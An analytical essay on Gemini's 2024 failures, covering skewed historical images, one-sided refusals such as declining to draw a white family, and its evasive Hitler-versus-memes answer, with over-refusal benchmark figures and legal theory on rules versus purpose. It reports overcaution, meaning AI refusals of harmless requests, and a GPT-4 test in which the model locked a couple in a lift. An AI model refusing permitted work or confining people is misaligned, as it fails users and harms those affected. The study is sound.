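Fixing this with a rule that Gemini must treat both sides alike would encourage the false balance in its answer about Hitler. A system has to judge whether two requests are comparable before it treats them alike. Equal treatment makes sense for two columnists who disagree about abortion, since the request is the same in each case and reasonable people hold both views. But the claim that some memes did more harm than Hitler is plainly false, so it shouldn't be treated as equal to the claim that Hitler did more harm.

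Gemini's evasions were inconsistent. One user, quoted by BGR, complained that it called a comparison of Hitler with Barack Obama "inappropriate" but said that a comparison of Hitler with Musk "requires careful consideration". The difference may reflect a political lean or only variation between replies, and one pair of replies isn't enough to tell which.

### Were these trick questions?

Many of the people asking wanted embarrassing answers from Gemini, and one might object that any chatbot will fail if enough people try to trip it up. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin made a similar defence in early March. He said that anyone who deeply tested a text model, including ChatGPT or Musk's chatbot Grok, would get some "pretty weird things", some of which would feel far left (Fortune, 2024). He added that Google did not know why Gemini leaned left in many cases and had not intended it to.

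The politics of Google's staff can't fully explain Gemini's answers, because rival chatbots gave similar ones. Musk called Gemini's answer about Jenner "extremely alarming", but The Daily Dot (2024) reported that Grok, which he had promoted as an anti-woke chatbot, gave a nearly identical reply when a fact-checker asked it the same question. Other users got more nuanced answers from Grok, though at least one of these also ended by rejecting misgendering "even in the face of global catastrophe". In 2023, ChatGPT had said that uttering a racial slur would be wrong even to prevent a nuclear war. Similar training data and safety training probably contributed.

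The objection is strongest as a defence of the answers about Jenner and paedophilia. The Jenner question describes a choice that nobody will ever face, and the paedophilia question uses one word for both an attraction and a crime, so a careful answer to either was always going to yield a bad quotation. The objection is weak for the question about Hitler and the memes, because the obvious answer was right, which isn't true of a trick question. It doesn't apply to the white family, the foie gras recipe or the oil company's job advert, since people ask for such things because they want them.

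As with the pictures, though, nobody knows how often Gemini gave such answers to people who weren't looking for them.

### Refusals and even-handedness in current models

Chatbots have clearly improved since Llama 2 and now rarely fail older tests of over-refusal, but they still misjudge less familiar cases. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models it examined refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older test, and 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless prompts that look harmful.

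Refusals can come from a separate filter rather than the model that writes the answers. On another difficult set of harmless prompts, a filter blocked 17.4% of those sent to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. Retraining the model would have fixed only about a quarter of these failures.

Models can refuse harmless requests much more often on specialised subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research prompts at several levels of risk. Three models refused more than half of the lowest-risk prompts, which were written to be legitimate. Across all levels, refusal rates ranged from 0.6% for three models to 94.9% for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the harmless prompts but 51.9% of the borderline ones. A model responding to the actual risk would have refused the borderline prompts more often.

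Other researchers have turned the critics' method of comparing mirror-image requests into systematic tests, with mixed results. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, used 556 pairs of English prompts that differed only in the political side or demographic group. Each of the six models it evaluated refused one prompt and answered the other in fewer than 5% of the pairs. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used mirrored prompts about international conflicts and found a wider spread, with one-sided full refusals ranging from none for two models to 18% for a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

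Counting refusals misses subtler differences, however, because a chatbot can answer both sides and still help one more. In an example from *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write "a blanket attack on Islam" and criticised particular laws and movements instead.

To capture such differences, Phan and colleagues had one language model grade others' answers to paired political requests. Sentiment consistency measures whether the tone and framing match across a pair, and helpfulness consistency measures whether each answer does what the user asked. A chatbot that hedges everything can score well on sentiment consistency and badly on helpfulness consistency, while one that enthusiastically argues whatever users ask it to will do the reverse.

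Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5% for sentiment and 72.8% for helpfulness, close to GPT-5.5's 38.0% and 76.3%. Phan and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, with rewards for both. Its sentiment score rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%, higher than any of the leading models they tested. They warn that rewarding only a balanced tone pushes a model towards hedging and refusal. This may explain answers like Gemini's in 2024, although Google has never said that it trained Gemini this way.

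*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) is the closest recent check on the Hitler question. It measured chatbots' positions on a range of political topics and recorded when they declined to take one. Only two answers on Nazism were refusals.

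## Does Google's explanation fit the evidence?

Google's fullest explanation of the failures is the post that Prabhakar Raghavan published on 23 February 2024, a day after the company announced its pause on pictures of people. He described what Google had wanted, when Gemini should have followed the request exactly, and what had gone wrong. His explanation fits the pictures of soldiers well but only partly fits the refusals. He wrote almost nothing about how Google came to release the feature in that state. Critics and former employees offered their own explanations, most of which are compatible with his.

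### What Google wanted

Raghavan wrote that people who ask for football players, or for someone walking a dog, may want "to receive a range of people". Google probably did have this aim, since Krawczyk had described it two days earlier and OpenAI had announced a similar one for its own image model in 2022. Pichai gave it again in May 2024, when Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked him how the model had generated something it never saw (Chang, 2024, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai and the Future of Search*). He talked about people in both Indonesia and the United States asking for teachers, doctors and nurses. That is a good reason to want variety, but it doesn't explain how the model produced the images.

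Raghavan also described requests that Gemini should follow exactly: those that specify who should appear, such as a Black teacher or a white veterinarian, and those that put people in a particular cultural or historical context. These are sensible exceptions, but he published them after the failure and didn't say whether Google had written them down beforehand. Either Google's guidance left them out or Gemini didn't follow it. Raghavan's statement that the tuning "failed to account for" such cases suggests that the guidance was incomplete, though he could have used the same words for a written exception that Gemini didn't follow.

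### Variety where it did not belong

The best-supported claim in the post is that Google's tuning ignored cases where the people shown should not vary. It explains the soldiers, the senators and the Scandinavian woman, and it is consistent with what outsiders learned about prompt rewriting.

Other leaders at Google described the same error. Demis Hassabis told the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona on 26 February that the feature was "well-intended" but that Google had applied it "too bluntly" to historical figures, Mobile World Live reported. Pichai told Chang that "we over applied, including cases where it should have never applied". The word "including" suggests that Google also applied the rule too strongly where it did belong. That would help explain why most of the women in Das's pictures of Australians, Americans, Britons and Germans were women of colour, which a missing exception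 for history would not explain.

Hassabis was less convincing about the cause. According to Bloomberg's *DeepMind Chief Says Google’s Bungled AI Faces Feature Is Returning Soon* (2024), he blamed the difficulty of launching a system that handles several media and called the problem "one of the nuances that comes with advanced AI". But a rule that adds ethnic terms to every prompt would go wrong in a very simple system too, and Google's ImageFX, which used the same image model, had drawn medieval English people correctly for Tom's Guide.

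Raghavan made a similar excuse when he wrote that "hallucinations are a known challenge with all LLMs". A hallucination is a falsehood that a language model makes up. If Gemini's rewriter added an ethnic term to the prompt because Google had tuned it to, the soldiers were not hallucinations, and Raghavan's own account of the tuning explains them better.

### Caution in one direction

Raghavan also claimed that the model became "way more cautious than we intended" and refused harmless prompts. He wrote that this happened "over time", which is puzzling because the public had used the feature for only three weeks. He may have meant successive rounds of tuning before the launch, or changes Google made afterwards.

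Excessive caution explains why Gemini refused harmless requests, but not why it refused requests for some groups more than others. In the Fox Business test of four families, for example, it refused only the request for a white family. Excessive caution about race should have affected all four requests. Raghavan came close to admitting the difference when he wrote that Google "did not want Gemini to refuse to create images of any particular group", but he didn't say what had caused it.

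A missing exception doesn't explain this refusal either. If Google had forgotten to exempt prompts that name a race, a request for a white family should have produced a family of another race or a mixed one. Instead, Gemini declined and cited stereotypes. The refusal also didn't serve the aim of showing a range of people, since a range includes white people. Google's training or instructions must have made Gemini treat the word "white" as riskier than words for other races.

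The model could have learned to treat white people as a warning sign without anyone intending it, even if people had labeled each training example sensibly. But publishing that explanation would have been more embarrassing for Google than saying "the model became way more cautious than we intended".

Raghavan was probably right to treat the refusals as a separate fault from the pictures. Platformer offered a simpler explanation, that prompt rewriting caused both. Rewriting could have caused some refusals, for instance if a rewritten prompt triggered a later safety check. But Gemini's stated reasons for refusing concerned the user's own request, so the chatbot probably refused before the image model was involved.

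### What Raghavan left out

Raghavan never mentioned prompt rewriting, and he used "tuning" without defining it. He didn't say who had approved the feature or what Google had tested before the launch. His post came two days before Nate Silver's question about Hitler, so he couldn't have discussed it, but Google didn't later give a comparable explanation of the text answers.

Pichai admitted bias in his memo, whereas Raghavan had called the images only inaccurate, offensive and embarrassing. Pichai didn't say what the bias was or where it came from.

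Sergey Brin was the most candid about testing. At a San Francisco hackathon in early March, he said that Google had "definitely messed up on the image generation" and that this was "mostly due to not thorough testing", according to a lightly edited transcript in Ben's Bites' *Google's Co-founder answers questions about Gemini and AGI*. He spoke informally and gave no details, but he had little reason to invent an embarrassing explanation.

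He was less sure about the text. He pointed to the odd answers of rival chatbots, but conceded that Gemini still needed work. He added that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a newer model not yet in the public app, shouldn't show much of the leftward lean that Google couldn't explain. If he was right, the lean came mostly from something particular to the public version, such as its tuning, rather than from the web text that all such models learn from. But the two versions differed in other ways, and he offered no measurements to compare them.

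Brin gave one figure, saying that the public version should by then be "at least 80 per cent better" on the test cases Google had covered. This can't be interpreted as a rate without the list of cases, but it does show that by March Google had prompts it could check the app against. He didn't address the more important question of whether Google had a comparable list in January.

### Whether ordinary requests were enough to expose it

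On the day Raghavan's post appeared, Silver argued on X that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed". In the post, which Stratechery reproduced, he said that requests such as those for Vikings or National Hockey League players were "the base case, not an edge case". He thought the question was how a company worth $1.8 trillion had approved something so predictable.

His hockey example complicates Raghavan's use of football players to illustrate a request that calls for variety. A request for NHL players looks almost identical, but most NHL players are white, so the same rule would misrepresent them. A tester who tried a list of sports would have found the problem within minutes.

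Silver and Raghavan can both be right about the mechanism, since a system that follows an instruction with no exceptions does what its developers told it and also fails to account for cases that should have been exceptions. They differ over how excusable the omission was. Silver has the better case, because people often ask for pictures of historical figures, and Peter Gostev, an outsider, had concluded two weeks before the pause that Gemini was overcompensating. But "exactly as instructed" is too strong for the refusals, since Google disowned them and nobody has produced an instruction to refuse pictures of white families.

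In Time, the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell explained how a team could miss such a predictable problem. She argued that developers should first work out how people will use and misuse a system, then design for each use. For Gemini, this could have meant adding a component to detect whether a user wanted a historical picture or a varied one, and whether the request was ambiguous or malicious.

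Mitchell thought the team had got part of the work largely right. It had foreseen that an image model would show too many white people in neutral or flattering scenes, and had acted on that. She suggested that this risk was easy to see because it could cause a public-relations disaster like the one in 2015, when Google Photos labelled Black people as gorillas. Mistakes about history had no such precedent at Google. Her explanation fits the results, since Gemini handled a request for a doctor sensibly but a request for a German soldier of 1943 absurdly.

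Mitchell's account is weakest on evidence from inside Google. She presented her view that the right people had lacked power as a guess, and she had a grievance as well as expertise, because Google had fired her after she and her colleagues warned of similar problems in language models. Her account also explains the refusals less well. An app whose makers had not thought about historical pictures would draw them badly, but it wouldn't necessarily refuse to draw a white family in the present day.

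### Culture and politics

On 21 February Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, thought the kindest interpretation of the pictures was that Google had overtrained its models because it feared criticism. He changed his mind after seeing Gemini's text answers. He reasoned that a company that was only afraid of criticism would not let its chatbot express such provocative opinions, and the opinions seemed to him to have a consistent viewpoint. Silver called that viewpoint "the politics of the median member of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors".

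Thompson's explanation drew on Edgar Schein, a scholar of organisations who argued that a successful company's shared assumptions become almost impossible for its members to question. He gave the example of Microsoft, whose staff celebrated finishing Windows Phone 7 with mock hearses for the iPhone and the BlackBerry. At Google, he argued, years of dominance in search had let some employees assume that the company should tell users what to believe. He wanted Google to remove those employees and the managers who had indulged them, up to and including Pichai.

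The best evidence for this view is that so many of the known errors lean the same way. Gemini praised only the columnist who supports abortion rights, and refused only the request for a white family. Accidental errors should be more evenly spread. But the people who collected these errors were mostly looking for left-wing bias, so the collection would look one-sided even if the app's errors were not. Musk's Grok gave nearly the same answer about Caitlyn Jenner. Politics is also a poor explanation for the images of Black Nazi soldiers, because no left-wing programme calls for them.

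Former employees said more about Google's culture than about Gemini. In *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024), several described pressure to recruit on grounds of race and sex, and said that engineers had to list the "DEI impact" (diversity, equity and inclusion) of even tiny software fixes. A former AI researcher, speaking anonymously, said that "the model is just a reflection of the people who trained it".

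The most prominent of these witnesses, Shaun Maguire, worked at Google's investment arm from 2016 to 2019 and had no first-hand knowledge of a feature that launched in 2024. The investment arm called his claims about its hiring "baseless and factually inaccurate". The researcher's remark is true in the weak sense that people decide how to train a model, but the model's answers don't necessarily match their opinions. Even people who wanted more diversity in films and offices would have been appalled by some of the pictures.

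David Kiferbaum, a business manager at Google until 2023, made a more useful argument about culture in his column *How Google Blew Up Its Open Culture and Compromised Its Product* (Kiferbaum, 2024). He recalled a 2017 training session at which colleagues shouted him down after he doubted that replacing the word "guys" would do much about the gender pay gap. He thought that people at Google could no longer ask awkward questions, and that this showed in Gemini. If so, the culture may have affected what colleagues felt able to say about Gemini more than what the engineers built. A tester who saw an Asian woman in a 1943 German uniform might have hesitated to report that Gemini was producing too much diversity.

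People close to the project, however, told Solana that the team had received a warning about "overdiversification" before the launch, and had understood that its diversity system worsened the results of even harmless requests. One person close to the system said "we spend probably half of our engineering hours on this". If the warning was real, Google had foreseen at least the general problem, and Brin's explanation about testing is incomplete. But Solana didn't name his sources or publish any documents, and he didn't report that the warning mentioned historical pictures.

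### The hurry to launch

Reed Albergotti, who published Pichai's memo, disagreed with the political explanation. He wrote that nobody at Google had set out to draw a female pope or to equate Musk with Hitler, and that the company had made technical errors while trying to reduce bias. He thought the fault lay in the guardrails on top of the models, and that competition had forced Google to develop products faster than it was used to. The journalist Matthew Yglesias also pointed to Google's rush to release AI products before they were ready.

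Albergotti added that the affair "isn't really about bias", although Pichai's memo, printed in the same article, conceded bias. The two statements can be reconciled because Albergotti was writing mainly about motives and Pichai about results, and a system can give biased answers without anyone having wanted it to.

Many people have said that Google was in a hurry, but most of their testimony concerns earlier products. In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, an unnamed former employee described the review of Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini. The source said that the reviewers judged Bard unsafe, and that a director edited their responses before sending them to the leadership. The director reportedly defended the decision by saying that Bard was only a preview. The source also said that product teams could refuse reviewers' requests to run tests, and that Google sometimes gave reviews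 to people who didn't understand the technology. Google replied that these were old claims from one person and that they inaccurately described how it launches AI products.

Scott Jenson wrote a month after leaving Google that a "stone cold panic" about being left behind had driven the AI projects he worked on there. He didn't mention Gemini's pictures, so his comment is evidence only of the mood at the company.

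Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025) summarised the most useful later evidence about the image feature itself, which came from a Wired investigation into Google's race to catch up with OpenAI. Before the launch, some employees tested a version of the image generator without its safeguards. A former employee told Wired that the prompt "rapist" tended to produce dark-skinned people, and that the testers asked for more time to fix such problems. The testers also urged the product team to block all pictures of people.

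The testers had recommended leaving people out, but Google included them at launch and removed them three weeks later. The testers' reported concern was the stereotypes that an image model produces by default, which is the opposite of the fault that users found. Android Authority suggested that Google then overcorrected for those stereotypes. This sequence is plausible, but it rests on a second-hand summary, and Google may have added its diversity instruction before the testers complained.

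The 2025 report also clarifies Brin's remark about testing. Google had tested the image generator, but perhaps for the wrong problem. If the testers looked mainly for racist stereotypes in the unguarded model, they might never have asked the finished app for a Viking. Each new safeguard needs its own test, because it can introduce a fault that tests for the old one don't catch. With a few more months, the team might have run that test, or it might have used the time to look for more stereotypes.

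Haste is a weaker explanation for what happened after the launch. Complaints were circulating on Reddit by 9 February, but Google did not pause the feature until 22 February. A team that had skipped checks to meet a deadline could have run them in those two weeks. Google's employees may have missed a few forum posts or, as Kiferbaum's argument would suggest, seen them and not wanted to bring them up.

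### Which explanations can be true together

Google wrote the diversity rule deliberately but may not have foreseen the results. Silver's view that Gemini followed its instructions is compatible with Albergotti's view that nobody wanted a female pope. Both fit Mitchell's argument that the team had planned for one kind of embarrassing picture but not another. A hurried launch would have left less time to notice the second kind, and a shared political outlook could have made everyone involved less likely to look for it.

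Some of the testimony conflicts. The former employee in Fox Business said that Google's leaders had stopped caring about fairness and bias in their rush to catch up, while Solana's source said that engineers spent half their time on diversity. Both accounts could be true if Google cut back its general reviews and put its effort into the one kind of bias most likely to make headlines. But the former employee was talking mostly about Bard, a year earlier, and Google's priorities may have changed.

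The accounts disagree more sharply about whether anyone at Google knew of the problem beforehand. Solana's sources described a warning that the app was "overdiversifying", while Brin described a failure of testing and Raghavan a failure to account for exceptions. The warning may not have included a picture of a Black Nazi, and a busy team could have treated it as a complaint about quality. In that case, the team knew about the tendency but not how bad its worst results would be.

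### What is documented, inferred and unknown

Google has admitted on the record that it tuned Gemini to show a range of people, that the tuning affected cases where it should not have applied, and that the app refused harmless requests. Brin has admitted that the testing was not thorough, and Pichai has admitted that some answers showed bias. None of these admissions depends on an anonymous source or a screenshot.

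The inference that prompt rewriting produced the pictures is very strong. The other explanations are less certain. Google's haste probably contributed, since people with different complaints about the company agree that it rushed, though few of them were describing the image feature. The staff's politics may have influenced which errors they noticed, but it is much harder to show that those politics determined what Gemini drew or wrote. The best evidence for such an influence is Gemini's one-sided refusals, but careless training could also have caused them.

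Nobody outside Google knows what the instructions for images contained, whether anyone typed a historical prompt into the finished app before 1 February, or why the word "white" led to more refusals. It is also unclear who approved the launch. Solana asked employees throughout the company, and none could name a person responsible for the failure. Pichai told his staff that Google would review what happened, but the company does not appear to have published the result.

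## What does it mean to apply a principle against its evident intent?

Pichai said that Google had "over applied" its rule about variety, which implies that a sound rule can give the wrong result in a particular case. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about such cases, mostly using examples about parks, dogs and railway stations. Their distinctions help explain what Gemini's failures have in common and how they differ.

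### Rules and their purposes

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer set out the most useful vocabulary in *Playing by the Rules* (Schauer, 1991) and summarised it the same year in an article, *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991). In his account, a rule is a general instruction with a reason behind it. He called the reason the rule's background justification, and "purpose" is a simpler word for it. If a restaurant puts up a sign reading "No dogs allowed" because dogs tend to bother customers, the purpose is to spare the customers, and the rule serves it by excluding a category that anyone at the door can recognise.

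The category rarely fits the purpose exactly. A rule is over-inclusive when its wording covers a case that its purpose gives no reason to cover, such as a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive when its wording misses one that its purpose does give a reason to cover, such as a bear. A minimum driving age of sixteen is both, since some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly and some adults don't.

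Image generators have had both faults too. An instruction to vary the people in every picture is over-inclusive when the picture is of a German soldier in 1943. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 seems to have been under-inclusive when it added diversity for "a group of rich people" but not for "rich people", even though the reason for variety was the same in both.

According to DeCew's review of Schauer's book, Schauer does not regard over- and under-inclusive rules as defective. A case that a rule fits poorly only raises the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it.

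Someone who treats the sign as a rule of thumb lets the guide dog in, because it won't bother anyone, while someone who treats the wording as a reason in itself keeps it out. Schauer called a rule treated in the second way "entrenched", and thought that a generalisation is a rule only to the extent that people treat it that way. He also described a compromise in which people make the best decision in each case but count the value of having a rule among their reasons.

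Gemini's diversity instruction worked like a firmly entrenched rule, though nobody at Google seems to have decided that it should. A restaurant owner who enforces a no-dogs rule against a guide dog might argue that exceptions cause quarrels at the door. Google has never offered a comparable reason for applying the instruction to images of the soldiers.

### The truck in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the famous example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park (Hart, 1958). The rule plainly covers a car, but it's not clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases in which someone has to decide whether the word applies.

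Hart thought that judges should make those decisions with some social aim in mind. A judge who decides mechanically might notice that an ordinary car runs on land, carries a person and moves under its own power, and treat those three features as the definition of a vehicle everywhere. He would then have to ban an electric toy car and admit bicycles, whatever the consequences.

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958) that purpose matters even in the core. Suppose local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller thought that an ordinary car seems an easy case only because every likely purpose of the rule, such as quiet or safety, would exclude it.

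Fuller added the example of a law against sleeping in railway stations. Police arrest a passenger who has nodded off upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. They also arrest a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but hasn't yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger has broken the law as written. Fuller asked whether a judge who freed the passenger and fined the other man would be unfaithful to the law, and he clearly thought not.

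In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), Schauer preferred Fuller's example of a passenger who falls asleep in a station where sleeping is banned to his example of a truck mounted as a war memorial in a park where vehicles are banned. A truck fixed to a pedestal may no longer be a vehicle, but the passenger was certainly sleeping, which the rule prohibited. Schauer also pointed out that the truck is puzzling only because words have some meaning apart from a rule's purpose, since nobody would think that a ban on vehicles applied to a war memorial made of poppies.

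Like the sleeping passenger, the German soldier clearly falls under the wording of the rule, because he is a person in a picture and the instruction is to vary the people in pictures. Hart's debatable cases therefore don't explain Gemini's worst images. They become important once a developer adds an exception for historical subjects, because "a 1943 German soldier" clearly fits that exception, but "a pope" may or may not.

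In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle described a remedy he called equity, the correction of a law where its generality makes it go wrong. Laws are written in general terms, and eventually a case arises that the lawmaker treated too simply. It is then right to decide as the lawmaker would have done if he had been present and had known about the case.

Aristotle blamed the error on the nature of practical affairs, which don't fit general statements, rather than on the law or the lawmaker. That is fair to a lawmaker who could not have listed every case in advance. It excuses Google less, because people from history are a common subject for pictures.

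### Testing four requests

These arguments suggest a test in three steps for whether someone has misapplied a rule:

1. State the rule's purpose, in its author's own words where possible.
2. Ask whether applying the rule to this case serves that purpose.
3. Ask whether the author would have exempted the case if someone had raised it beforehand.

If applying the rule does not serve its purpose and the author would have made an exception, then applying it was a mistake by the author's own standards. The second condition comes from Aristotle's imagined lawmaker, and it is needed because authors sometimes knowingly accept that a rule will fit some cases badly. Lawmakers who set the driving age at sixteen know that some fifteen-year-olds drive well, but they would still refuse to exempt them because judging each teenager's maturity would take too much work. An official who turns away a careful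 fifteen-year-old has therefore applied the rule correctly.

The word "beforehand" is there because almost any author will disown a result after it has caused a scandal. Any claim about what the author would have said earlier is always partly a guess. The guess is safer when the author would have given up nothing by making the exception, or when others had already written a similar one.

Raghavan explained the purpose of the image rule when he wrote that Google wanted the feature to "work well for everyone" among users all over the world. Showing a variety of people serves that purpose when someone asks for a picture of a doctor, because the user hasn't said what the doctor should look like and doctors of every ethnicity exist. Google had no reason to exempt this request, and the rule applies to it as intended.

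Showing a 1943 German soldier as Black clearly misapplies the principle of variety, because it gives no user a better picture. Users in Jakarta and Chicago who ask for such a soldier want the same thing, someone who could have been in that army. Google would have lost nothing by exempting these requests. OpenAI's 2022 rule, which skipped prompts that specified race or gender, shows that developers already thought of variety as meant for requests that left those details open.

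The refusal to draw a white couple involved a different rule, Gemini's caution about harmful images. Raghavan said Google had wanted to avoid violent or sexually explicit pictures and pictures of real people. A glamour shot of an invented couple is none of these, and if the word "glamour" had been the problem, Gemini should have refused to draw the Chinese couple too. Google would surely have exempted the request, since it did not want an app that would draw couples of every race except white.

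The question about Hitler and Musk's memes is harder to test, because Google never published the purpose of whatever guidance made Gemini so reluctant to judge. The usual purpose of neutrality is to avoid pushing users towards one political side. Saying that Hitler did more harm pushes hardly anyone towards a side, so refusing to say it doesn't serve that purpose. It is easy to guess how Google would have answered if someone had raised the question in January. But the verdict is weaker here because the first step relies on a reasonable reader's idea of the purpose instead of Google's own words.

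### Why "a pope" is harder

A request for "a pope" doesn't show whether the user wants a historical picture or an imagined one. A teacher may want a picture for a lesson on the medieval Church, and variety would make it worse. A novelist may be planning a book about the first African pope or the first woman to hold the office, and a traditional picture would be useless to her. The second step of the test, deciding whether variety serves its purpose, therefore depends on information that the prompt leaves out.

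The third step doesn't settle it either. If someone had raised the case at Google beforehand, one employee might have called the papacy a historical subject and another a job, like "doctor". Both would have had a point, because the papacy has a long history in which every pope has been a man and most have been European, but it is also an office that someone will hold next year.

The test still helps with the pictures that Gemini produced. The famous pair, the Black man and the Indian woman, included nobody who looked like a typical pope of the past, so it failed even as an attempt at variety. It also failed to make the feature work for everyone, because anyone who wanted an ordinary pope got nothing. A mixed set that included those two pictures might have been a reasonable response to a vague request.

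### Three different faults

The soldier, the couple and the question about Hitler went wrong in different ways, so the same repair wouldn't fix them all.

In the soldier case, the instruction was too broad because it lacked an exception. Gemini correctly classified the request as one for a picture of a person, and the instruction covered pictures of people.

The rule had no such defect in the case of the white couple. Even read literally, a ban on harmful images doesn't cover a picture of a white couple. Gemini misclassified a harmless request, like a waiter who enforces "No dogs allowed" against a child with a toy dog. Rewording the rule would not fix this kind of mistake, because Gemini needed to get better at recognising which requests are harmful.

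The question about Hitler put two principles in conflict. Raghavan wrote that Gemini tries to give factual answers, and its replies suggest that it also tried to stay neutral. If neither takes priority, a chatbot may try to satisfy both, which would explain why Gemini gave the relevant facts but no verdict.

Considering the purposes of two principles can show that they only appear to conflict. Neutrality served no real purpose in the question about Hitler, so it didn't seriously conflict with truth. A question about whether vaccines cause autism is different. The evidence is clear that they don't, but many people strongly believe they do and would feel that a plain answer pushed them. Both principles then apply for good reasons, and a developer has to decide which comes first.

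The conflict between variety and accuracy can likewise be apparent or real. It is only apparent for the soldier, because variety wouldn't improve his picture, but the pope presents a real conflict, since variety might serve some of the people asking and accuracy might serve others.

Such conflicts are common in written guidance for AI. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) examines principles that the AI company Anthropic collected from the public, and finds that a call for the most helpful response often clashed with rules about safety. Ranking the rules is not always enough to prevent problems. The paper also describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which have an explicit order. When told that the city was locked down because of a deadly virus, the model shut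 a couple in the lift to keep them safe. The law against letting humans come to harm was rightly at the top, but GPT-4 read it broadly enough to justify locking people up.

### Do people follow the text or the purpose?

Hart and Fuller both relied on readers to share their intuitions. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020) tested those intuitions in four studies. In the first, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant owner who banned dogs after one had run around barking, and judged whether various customers had broken the rule. Almost everyone (96%) thought a customer with another badly behaved dog had broken it, and 7% thought a customer with a goldfish had.

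The volunteers were split almost evenly over the guide dog, with 48% saying that its owner had broken the rule. Yet 90% said the same about a customer whose silent, motionless dog looked like a toy in her bag. Both animals were dogs, and the volunteers rated them about equally unlikely to bother anyone, so neither the rule's wording nor its stated purpose can explain such a large gap.

The third step of the test could explain it. An owner would very probably have exempted guide dogs if asked, but might well have refused to exempt quiet dogs in handbags. The study didn't test this explanation, and sympathy for the person with the guide dog would have had the same effect.

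In the second study, 200 people judged cases under four rules, including Hart's ban on vehicles and Fuller's ban on sleeping in stations. They called an act a violation 62% of the time when it broke a rule's wording without harming its purpose, and 22% of the time when it harmed the purpose but complied with the wording. The wording clearly counted for more, but it didn't fully determine their judgments.

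That preference depended on how the researchers asked. In the fourth study, participants who also had to say whether the person in the story deserved moral blame were more likely to see a violation in over-inclusive cases than in under-inclusive ones. Those who did not have to judge blame rated both kinds of case about the same. Struchiner and colleagues suggested that being able to give a moral opinion separately led people to treat the question about the rule as one about its wording. Most participants were Brazilian, and other legal cultures may differ.

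Participants in the studies judged whether somebody had broken a rule. A person can think that the guide dog's owner broke the rule and still want the restaurant to let him in, so the 62% doesn't show that most people would have drawn the soldiers as Gemini did.

### Do language models?

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested 13 language models on the same kind of case in five experiments. The first compared 115 people with four models, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The rules concerned dogs, vehicles, shoes and the shooting of wild animals. Some of the cases had been online for years, so the models might have memorised people's answers. The researchers wrote the others after the models' training had ended.

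All four models responded to both the wording and the purpose, in the old stories and the new. Nunes and colleagues had designed the new stories to match the old ones, but people and all four models gave the wording slightly less weight in the new ones. Memorised answers could not easily have caused that shift.

A later experiment used models available in July 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and varied how much they reasoned before answering. The amount of reasoning made no detectable difference for most models, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave less weight to the wording as it reasoned more. In contrast, people in earlier research relied more on the wording when they had to wait fifteen seconds before answering than when they had to answer within four.

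Language models can evidently take a rule's purpose into account, so Gemini's failure probably wasn't a simple lack of ability. But in these experiments, the models were told the purpose and asked directly whether someone had broken the rule. Gemini's rewriter only had to expand a prompt, and nobody outside Google knows whether its instructions mentioned a purpose. A model that can judge exceptions when asked about them may not check for them otherwise.

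Models are not yet reliable judges either. *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes research on legal interpretation in which leading models agreed with people to some extent but could still give an implausible answer to a yes-or-no question.

Models also disagree with each other about whether a principle has been followed. He et al. had five openly available models judge whether real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's principles for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about recognising equality and protection against discrimination, which has a similar aim to a diversity instruction, at least one dissented in more than 85%.

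All five models tended to read rules broadly, although most read a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism more narrowly. A broad reading applies a rule to cases that fit its purpose but not its wording, which is right when the wording covers too little. Gemini instead needed to make exceptions for cases that the wording did cover. Simply telling a model to follow the spirit of a diversity instruction might therefore lead it to add variety in even more places.

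### Google may have supplied the purpose afterwards

Raghavan wrote after the pause, when he had good reason to describe Google's motives favorably. Margaret Mitchell suspected that the company had been worried about bad publicity, which a company is unlikely to admit in a blog post.

This makes no difference for the soldier, because every likely purpose leads to the same verdict, as with the noisy car in Fuller's park. If the real purpose was to avoid embarrassing headlines, a picture of a Black man in Nazi uniform served that purpose even worse than it served users around the world. If the purpose was to correct stereotypes in the training pictures, there was nothing to correct, because the German army was in fact white.

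Schauer distinguished the purpose a reasonable person would see in a law from what its drafters actually had in mind. Interpreting a company's principle by its reasonable purpose avoids guessing what the company was thinking, but it can credit the company with better reasons than it had.

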